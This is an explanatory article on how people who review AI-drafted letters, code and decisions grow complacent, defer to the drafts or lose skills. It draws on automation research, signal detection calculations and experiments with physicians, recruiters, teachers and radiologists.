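# Skill Loss and Complacency When People Review AI Drafts: The Evidence and How Firms Can Monitor It

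## What a person does when reviewing an AI draft

Reviewing an AI draft means checking something an AI system has produced, such as a letter, code or an analysis, then accepting, correcting or rejecting it before anyone uses it. Doctors now do this with replies to patients, and programmers do it with changes to software. Knowledge workers told researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon that AI had shifted their effort from producing material towards verifying it.

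Employers and lawmakers treat the reviewer as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) that the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

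People who study automation use several terms for the ways human review weakens. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. Automation bias is following a system's wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Skill decay, also called atrophy or deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Someone who learns a job with AI from the first day may instead never go through skill formation, the first acquisition of an ability through practice and feedback. Much of the research on these problems comes from cockpits, control rooms and x-ray reading, and some of it predates AI drafts by decades.

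### One review, step by step

Suppose a man writes to his doctor through the clinic's online portal to ask whether he needs antibiotics for a dry cough he has had for three weeks. By the time the doctor opens the message, the software has attached a draft reply. It is a kind, well-written paragraph about coughs that linger after a cold, with advice to drink fluids and to call if he develops a fever. Every sentence is true, but the draft omits that he started taking lisinopril five weeks ago. Lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug from a class that commonly causes a dry cough.

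Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, break this kind of work into five steps. The user assesses the task, writes a prompt, evaluates the result, accepts, regenerates or edits it, and then completes the task. In a patient portal, the software may take over the first two steps, so a doctor can see a draft reply before she has thought about the patient's message. At a large New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 2025).

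She starts by reading, which requires attention and an understanding of what the patient wanted to know. She will not catch this error by reading alone, because nothing on the page is wrong.

Next she has to compare the draft with independent evidence, meaning evidence that reached her by some other route. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* acknowledges that some patient messages need current medications or medical history for an accurate reply. Here she needs medical knowledge just to know that a cough is a reason to open the medication list. It is also easy to overestimate how independent the evidence is. Gan and Gan describe a reviewer and a second AI model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Similarly, an out-of-date medication list would mislead both the doctor and the drafting software.

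Then she must use her judgment to connect the lisinopril on the list with the cough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, suggests that this kind of checking is hard when the software writes a diagnostic conclusion in fluent prose, because it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion independently. When software marks a suspicious spot on an image, the doctor can check it easily by looking at the spot. No trial has tested this hypothesis, but it fits the cough case well enough, since a doctor who could not have thought of lisinopril herself has little chance of noticing its absence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that prose and code often have no single correct answer to check against, so the reviewer needs a sense of the whole range of acceptable replies.

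Editing a reply takes the same knowledge as writing one. The doctor must decide whether to ask a follow-up question or change the drug, and say so in words the patient will understand. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a near-universal need to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them in live trials. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI replies with physicians' own, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports their conclusion that physicians may spend more time editing than they would have spent writing. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, attributes this to excess length, skipped follow-up questions, and irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. A doctor who discards the draft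 and writes a new reply has also reviewed it, and gets some practice at writing replies.

Finally, she decides whether to approve the reply. To do this, she needs to know what would happen if it were wrong and when to pass the question to a colleague.

A programmer who reviews an AI-written code change goes through the same steps with different materials. She reads the changed lines, then compares them with the original request, the parts of the program that depend on them, and the test results. She judges whether some unusual input would break the new version, edits it, and approves it for release. The comparison requires knowledge of this particular program as well as fluency in the programming language. She can also trust the test results too much. A passed test is evidence only about the cases it covers, and Gan and Gan note that code can compile even when an automated scanner has failed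 to analyse it, so a change can go live with one of its checks missing.

### Four ways to miss the same error

Suppose the doctor approves the cough reply unchanged. At least four different stories could lie behind that one click.

| What went wrong | In the cough case | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| She did not look | She never opened the medication list | More time per message, or the list displayed beside the draft |
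| She deferred to the draft | She saw lisinopril, thought of the side effect, and assumed the software had allowed for it | Forming her own view before she sees the draft |
| She has lost the skill | She knew the link ten years ago, and it no longer comes to mind | Regular work without AI, with feedback |
| She never had the skill | She learned the job by approving drafts and never met the link | Teaching, followed by supervised practice |

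These remedies can't replace one another. Telling a doctor to check more carefully may help if she skips the medication list, but if she has forgotten what lisinopril does, she will look at the list for longer and still miss the problem. A pharmacology course won't help a doctor who knows the pharmacology but has only forty seconds per message. Research on diagnostic error in general is consistent with this. Sánchez reports that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to a comparable degree, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent benefits. A doctor who has forgotten the relevant knowledge may need only a refresher, while one who never had it has to learn it from the beginning.

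In all four stories, the record shows only a faulty reply that the doctor approved. Radiology research shows how much more information is needed to tell misses apart. Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest x-rays for lung nodules, in an early study described in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, they rested near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer than that but still did not report a nodule. Most of the misses therefore occurred even though the radiologist had looked at or near the nodule. Even this sorting is rough, because different abnormalities take different lengths of time to recognise and a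 single cut-off may misclassify some of them, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Eye tracking also cannot show whether a radiologist has lost a skill or never acquired it.

Some misses also have no lasting cause. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) asked students to find a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice, in a mixed order. If a person misses 10% of the targets each time, she should miss about 1% of them on both occasions if the misses are random (0.10 × 0.10), but the same 10% twice if certain displays always cause a miss. With clear letters on a plain background, the rate of double misses was almost exactly what would be expected by chance. Checking a doctor's letter is a very different task, and errors that depend on knowledge should repeat far more often. Still, the experiment is a reason not to infer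 a lasting problem from one slip by a capable person.

Telling the causes apart therefore takes several observations. A manager could give the doctor similar messages with no draft attached. If she now spots the drug, she more likely missed it before because she deferred to the draft or wasn't paying attention. If she misses it repeatedly, she probably lacks the knowledge, and only a record of her earlier work can show whether she ever had it.

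### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper that predates AI drafts by some forty years, describes both people losing skills and people never acquiring them. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Engineers in these settings had automated much of the routine control and left a human operator to watch the system and take over when something went wrong.

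She argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly the hard work of noticing that something is wrong, working out what, and fixing it. Those abilities come from the routine work that the machine now does. Manual skills lose their timing and refinement without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching alone is not enough. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when a fault makes the plant behave abnormally and the job calls for more skill than usual.

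Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her time relied on skills that the people monitoring them had acquired earlier, as manual operators, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

A firm installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and an "approve" button seems unlikely to do better. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest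 investment in operator training.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little direction, and argue that overseeing them wears down the abilities that oversight needs. An AI draft, however, doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, so she doesn't need an operator's quick reactions. She also handles drafts all day instead of waiting for a rare emergency, and every draft she rewrites gives her some practice. But Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a faulty draft can look exactly like a sound one. Bainbridge's paper gives a mechanism for skill loss and good reasons to expect it, but no rate of decline for office work. Direct evidence of decline under AI is still thin, though in one Polish study, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was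 introduced and 22.4% afterward.

### Hits, false alarms and the flagging threshold

We need a way to score reviewers to know whether they are getting worse. Gan and Gan base their scoring on signal detection theory, a standard method for measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are faulty. She flags 12 of the faulty drafts and 49 of the 980 sound ones. Her hit rate, the share of faulty drafts she flags, is 12/20, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound drafts she flags, is 49/980, or 5%.

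Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer who flagged all 1,000 drafts would have a perfect hit rate. Accuracy is an even worse measure. Someone who approved every draft unread would score 98%, while this reviewer, who catches most of the errors, scores only 94.3%.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a proportion p of the area lies. For this reviewer, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) is about −1.64, so d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.05) ≈ 1.90. Because the curve is symmetrical, z(0.60) + z(0.95) gives the same result. A d′ of zero would mean that she flags sound and faulty drafts equally often and cannot tell them apart.

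The formula assumes that each draft arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. It also assumes that these levels form a bell curve for sound drafts and a second bell curve, of the same width but with a higher average, for faulty ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. The reviewer flags any draft that arouses more suspicion than her flagging threshold. She can move this threshold without becoming any better or worse at telling sound drafts from faulty ones.

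Suppose her manager complains about delays and she becomes more reluctant to flag, until her false-alarm rate falls to 1%. If her d′ is still 1.90, then z(hit rate) = 1.90 − 2.33 = −0.43, so her hit rate is about 33%.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Faulty drafts caught, of 20 | Sound drafts flagged, of 980 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 12 | 49 | 1.90 |
| 1% | about 33% | about 7 | about 10 | 1.90 |

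She now misses about 13 errors where she used to miss 8, although her skill has not changed. Reviewers can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In a calculation by Gan and Gan, an organisation that catches 50.0% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 78.9% if it tolerated a 20% rate. These conversions hold only if the two bell curves have the same width, and Gan and Gan recommend a different index when test results show that they don't.

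A fall in d′ is more worrying than a shift in threshold, but it does not identify the cause either. If the original reviewer starts approving every second draft unread and reviews the rest as before, her hit rate drops to 30% and her false-alarm rate to 2.5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.44. Her measured ability to tell good drafts from bad has fallen, even though she judges the drafts she reads as well as ever.

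## Why people check less when automation is usually right

After forty sound drafts in a row, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be sound too, while phone calls and waiting patients also need attention. Research on cockpit automation attributes complacency largely to this combination of a reliable system and competing work.

### How attention moves to other work

The doctor with the cough message might begin her first week by opening the medication list for every draft. Most of the time the list changes nothing, so opening it starts to seem like a waste of time. She also doesn't notice right away when she skips a check, as she would if she neglected a phone call. She therefore opens the list less often, and sooner or later she doesn't open it for a draft that is faulty.

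The habit of checking less is hard to correct because nobody tells the reviewer when she misses an error. Suppose she receives 200 drafts a week, 2% of them are faulty, and a careful check catches 60% of the faulty ones. If she checks every draft, she finds an average of 2.4 errors a week. If she checks one in four, she finds 0.6. The software then seems four times as reliable to her, although only her rate of checking has changed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people who use AI agents similarly said that further checking seemed less worthwhile after repeated successes.

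In the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had to do a tracking task by hand, manage the fuel and check for system malfunctions, all at once. An automatic routine was also set to detect malfunctions but missed some, and the experimenters measured how many of those the participants caught. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

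After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to manage tracking and fuel.

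This experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant condition included automation that was consistently poor. It therefore didn't directly test whether better automation makes users careless, though people often cite it as proof of that. One reading is that people settle into a routine with any system that behaves the same way for long enough, and look again when its behaviour changes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) uses a computer simulation of human performance to reproduce the basic effect, the effect of variable reliability, and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator. The simulation can't prove that people work the same way, but it suggests that complacency needn't involve a bad attitude.

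Experience doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They argue that the two overlap because attention is central to both. A doctor who glances at the medication list without thinking about it has arguably both failed to look and deferred to the draft. The conclusion about training predates AI drafts, but it is a good reason to doubt that an annual reminder to "review carefully" will do much.

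How much of the job the machine takes over may also matter. Researchers classify automation by stage (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and by how much the machine does within each stage. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and, less consistently, had a lighter workload. But they performed worse when the automation failed, and they knew less about what was going on. On this scale, software that writes a complete reply to a patient automates more than software that only highlights the patient's current medications.

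Jamieson and Skraaning, who looked at studies of complex work settings, doubt that the meta-analysis's ranking method can support its conclusions. The method puts each study's levels of automation in order and compares that order with results ranked by statistical significance. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of an effect, so a manager can learn little from this ranking about how much worse her staff would perform.

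Evidence from cars is mixed too. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior, and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload when drivers used partial automation. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others failed to replicate this. So complacency is a real risk in the laboratory, but automated tasks may not all produce it to the same degree.

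### Long watches, rare errors and losing track

Researchers have documented three other reasons why people miss failures. They often occur alongside complacency, but each calls for something different.

Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people doing vigilance tasks, which involve watching for occasional signals, detect fewer of them the longer they watch. According to Grier (2003), only 2% to 5% of the events in a typical laboratory vigilance task are signals, and the proportion may be lower in real jobs. The observer may have no other task, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had competing tasks. Watching can still be mentally demanding and stressful, and Grier's article discusses how to reduce both the demands and the stress. A break might help a reviewer who is tired, but it would not help one who has too many other things to do.

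Another reason is that errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when those targets are rare. One explanation is that a reviewer who knows errors are rare sets a higher threshold for flagging a draft, because any given suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm.

We can calculate how large this effect would be for a reviewer who sets her threshold perfectly. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.90, and let p be the error prevalence, the share of drafts that contain an error. If a missed error is k times as costly as a false alarm, her total cost is lowest when she puts the threshold at

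d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(k × p)]/d′

measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion that a sound draft arouses. Her miss rates would then be as follows.

| Error prevalence | Errors missed if a miss and a false alarm cost the same | Errors missed if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 58% | 16% |
| 2% | 86% | 45% |

These figures are calculated for an ideal reviewer whose d′ never changes, not measured from real reviewers. Planting errors is one way to raise the prevalence of errors again.

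But a higher miss rate doesn't always mean that more errors get through. In the right-hand column, a reviewer who misses 16% of errors when 10% of drafts are faulty lets about 16 faulty drafts through in every 1,000. With the better software, only 2% of drafts are faulty. She misses 45% of those, but only about 9 in every 1,000 drafts get through with an error, so the clinic is safer.

The remaining problem is losing track of the current situation. Endsley and Kiris studied this "out-of-the-loop" problem in 1995, and Gan and Gan cite their work to distinguish an expert who hasn't followed recent events from one whose competence has declined. If software has handled a patient's last five messages and the doctor reads only the sixth, she may know lisinopril well and still be unaware that the patient stopped taking it on Tuesday. She can catch up by spending a few minutes reading the earlier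 messages.

### When checking less makes sense

A sensible person will check a system less if it is nearly always right. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency, pointing out that we cannot call someone complacent until we know how much checking would have been best. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for aviation accident investigators, quotes their 2000 warning that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals."

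The objection is strong because anyone who checks less than everything will occasionally miss something. A pilot who looks at a gauge as often as she should will still miss a failure that occurs between two looks. An investigator who knows only that she missed it can't tell whether she was complacent.

A small example shows what a benchmark could look like. An insurance company has a reviewer check AI-drafted letters against the customer's file. Each check takes three minutes and costs $3 in wages. She catches 60% of faulty letters when she checks, and a faulty letter that goes out costs the company $500 on average. The expected saving from one check is

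error rate × 0.60 × $500

which is $300 times the error rate. Checking pays if this comes to more than $3, so the break-even error rate is 1%. At an error rate of 2%, each check saves $6 and is well worth doing. At 0.5% it saves only $1.50, and the company loses money by insisting on it.

False alarms raise the break-even error rate slightly. If she wrongly flags 5% of sound letters and each false alarm costs $10 to sort out, the error rate has to reach about 1.2% before checking pays. The cost of a mistake matters far more. If a mistake would cost $5,000, checking pays at an error rate of just over 0.1%. A reviewer who skims every letter equally could therefore be wasting time on routine letters and being complacent about important ones.

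The reviewer in the example also needs to know the error rate for this type of letter, which she can't judge well from experience if she has stopped checking. The rate can change overnight when the company updates the software. Some checking is worth doing just to find out whether further checking is still unnecessary, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the idea of a benchmark to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. In that model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Previously published data showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in other conditions. However, their monitoring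 became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. Perhaps they were still learning how to divide their attention.

These results mean that poor monitoring can have an explanation other than complacency, but they don't rule complacency out, because people did fall short of the benchmark. The choice of benchmark also matters, because the right amount of checking depends heavily on reliability in the insurance example and not at all in the flight model.

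### The recruiter experiment

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested directly whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He began with a mathematical model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives her a signal s between 0 and 1, and a number a describes its precision. If a proportion p of candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

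P = s^(a−1) × p / [s^(a−1) × p + (1 − s)^(a−1) × (1 − p)]

She can follow the AI at no cost, or she can investigate at a cost C and find the right answer for certain. She investigates only if P lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range she is already confident enough. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so she investigates less often.

The table shows this calculation for a case where half the candidates are good and C is 0.1. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and her payoff is the value of her decisions minus the cost of her investigations.

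| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases where she just follows the AI | Accuracy of the two together | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 1) | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| 75% (a = 2) | 20% | 99.0% | 0.91 |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 59% | 98.4% | 0.94 |
| 97% (a = 5) | 90% | 99.3% | 0.98 |

The combined accuracy of the recruiter and the AI drops as the AI improves from useless to good, then recovers as it becomes nearly perfect. The recruiter is better off at every step, because the effort she saves matters more to her than the accuracy she loses. By her own standards she isn't complacent, though an employer who cares only about accuracy would disagree. The drop is small in this model, and it depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic but expects the same tension in a model where effort only makes her more likely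 to be right.

For the experiment, he hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software engineering job, purely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths. The recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, and the website recorded their clicks and how long they spent.

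He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was about 75% accurate, one that was about 85% accurate, or recommendations that were always right. He told them in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They judged four applicants unaided and then eight with whatever help their group received, learning after each decision whether they were right. The main results cover the last 32 applicants, for whom the recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

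These were older AI systems. Software engineers had written the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier study, to predict people's mathematical ability from survey data. The systems recommended whether to interview someone and did not draft anything for the recruiter to read.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
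| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

The figures for accuracy and time are Dell'Acqua's estimated effects added to the average for recruiters without AI. The clearest result is how long recruiters spent on each application. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took about ten seconds, or 50%, longer. The weaker AI seems to have slowed people down, so "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading name for what happened. The recruiters' clicks did not differ clearly between the two AI groups.

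The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the weaker AI had a one-point lead in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the scale that also counts confidence, their lead was about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the adjustments). Most of the benefit of the weaker AI came from the more experienced recruiters. The extra time fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the main task to about 8 in the second, with no clear loss of accuracy.

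The row on matching decisions also needs care, because a recruiter who ignored the AI would still agree with it fairly often. If she were right 72.3% of the time and her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would match the 75% AI in about 61% of cases and the 85% AI in about 66%. Recruiters with the better AI matched it more often than that, which suggests it influenced them. Those with the weaker AI matched it less often, as if some had deliberately disagreed with it.

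In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) raises another problem with the experiment, which is that the two sets of instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The AI's real accuracy also differed, so we can't tell whether the recruiters were responding to the numbers, the wording or their own experience in the practice rounds. Collins doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the differences in their time and effort.

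*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from the HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and still cites the study as a 2022 working paper. "Clear and striking" fits the ten extra seconds much better than it fits the accuracy scores.

Collins would also take the human out of simple predictions like this one. Recruiters who used the AI that was 85% accurate on its own were right only 74.4% of the time, because they overruled it too often. Dell'Acqua could make that comparison because he had a test score for every applicant. A clinic has no such score for its letters to patients, so it can't easily tell whether its doctors' edits make the drafts better or worse.

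## What reviewers of AI drafts miss

Researchers can make up for the lack of an answer key by asking people to review AI output with known errors and counting the errors that remain.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) reports a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area. They read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

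PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, they missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. PcMED Project gives the average as 66.6%, but Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, which would make the average at least 67.5%.

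Medical Economics also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people per reply, sent the faulty replies without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the reply and left the error in. A manager therefore can't assume that a doctor who edited a draft found the error in it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

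The study was small and included only four errors. All of the physicians had AI drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Doctors in a real clinic can also ignore the software. At the New York health system mentioned earlier, clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts.

### Errors that need knowledge

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which they had to accept or flag as wrong. The researchers had written these figures by hand, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models had made with such tables. They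 based their results on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

| What was wrong with the figure | How often reviewers caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number itself, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules needed to catch the last kind of error were at the bottom of every screen, but many reviewers probably didn't understand them well enough to apply them. Their answers about one correct figure, for the company BlackBerry, suggest this. To see that it was correct, a reviewer had to know that companies can count the emissions from their electricity using either the contracts they have signed or the average for the local grid. Only 21% of people got this one right. The rest flagged the figure as an error, which they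 would not have done if they had simply trusted the AI.

A doctor who defers to the draft and one who doesn't know the drug both approve a faulty reply, so an experiment that planted only errors would not have distinguished them. They respond differently when the draft is sound but looks odd.

Reviewers were right about 66% to 68% of the time overall, not far above the 57% they would have scored by flagging all seven figures without looking. They were members of the public paid about two pounds for a short task, so an accountant who reads such tables every week would presumably do better.

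### Anchoring on the answer already given

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards an answer they have already seen. Reviewing a draft invites anchoring because the reviewer starts with a finished answer and decides how far to move from it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, measured how much a suggested mark influenced the marks given by 1,339 teachers in Greece. Before giving a mark, each teacher saw one student's exercise with its five parts already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four correct parts and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

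The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points off.

| | Suggested mark said to come from a colleague | Suggested mark said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fair mark 8, so the suggested 5 was harsh | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Fair mark 2, so the suggested 5 was lenient | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

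Even when the teachers thought a colleague had suggested the mark, they were well off the fair mark, which they could have worked out by counting the ticks. The AI label increased their error only when the suggestion was harsh. The estimated increase was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted difference between the two averages was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient suggestions, the difference between the labels could easily be chance (p = 0.685).

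Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence." Consistent with this, teachers who let a harsh mark stand tended to rate the AI's ability more highly. But they gave those ratings after marking, and Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that a teacher who has just accepted a mark has a reason to speak well of the AI that set it.

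Monash Business School also says that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, but the evidence does not establish these differences between groups. The effect was statistically significant only in those groups, but Silicon Canals reports that some of the confidence intervals overlap.

Every teacher in this experiment saw a suggested mark, so we can't separate anchoring from disagreement with the researchers' arithmetic. Some teachers may have disagreed because they give credit for effort, for instance. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, have registered a further trial that includes grading without AI. The first experiment was also easy by design. It measured whether teachers would overrule a mark they could see was wrong, which is a different problem from finding a hidden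 error after marking dozens of scripts in an evening.

AI suggestions can sway reviewers much more when the right answer is harder to see. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

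| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the misleading cases wrong. The AI gave only a category, with no persuasive prose, so people can defer to a machine even when it doesn't write fluently. The drop may overstate the harm from the AI, because the figures in the middle column include any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions. On their own, they might have scored less than 80%.

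Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that the professional radiologists in their experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, and that having the predictions did not improve their performance on average. This is compatible with Dratsch's seemingly opposite result, because a radiologist who gives the AI any weight will sometimes follow it into an error, even if she would be right more often overall by trusting it more. The wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study show the harm from misplaced trust, while Agarwal and colleagues looked at the balance over all cases.

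Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. That is a mistake if both depend on the same image, because a misleading shadow can cause both the radiologist and the software to err. An out-of-date medication list can cause the same problem.

People's general opinion of AI also seems to matter. In the emissions experiment, participants who liked AI and automation accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics flagged more figures, both correct and wrong, and were more accurate overall. However, only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had completed the attitude survey, and people who distrust AI may differ from others in ways that make them better at reading tables. The Greek teachers were, on average, reluctant to let AI grade (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, as Silicon Canals reports), but they still deferred more to a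 harsh AI than to a harsh colleague.

### Fluent writing and missing parts

Many people suspect that fluent writing makes errors harder to notice because readers take fluency as a sign that the content is right. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, ran the study that comes closest to testing what reviewers of AI drafts miss. It asked 903 knowledge workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two flaws. It described a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by help-desk requests. One group read a rough version, another read a version that an AI had polished, and a third read the polished version with an "Early Draft" label.

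People who read the polished version were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the wrong measure. Atlassian doesn't report how many people caught either flaw, so the 22% fall could be a drop in the detection rate from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to 7.8%.

The participants spent 62% more time on the polished version of the proposal and read it 31% slower, so they weren't skimming. If "slower" refers to words per minute, the polished version must have been about 12% longer (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12), so some of the effect might come from length or formatting. The participants thought of the proposal as a colleague's work, so they probably weren't deferring to a machine.

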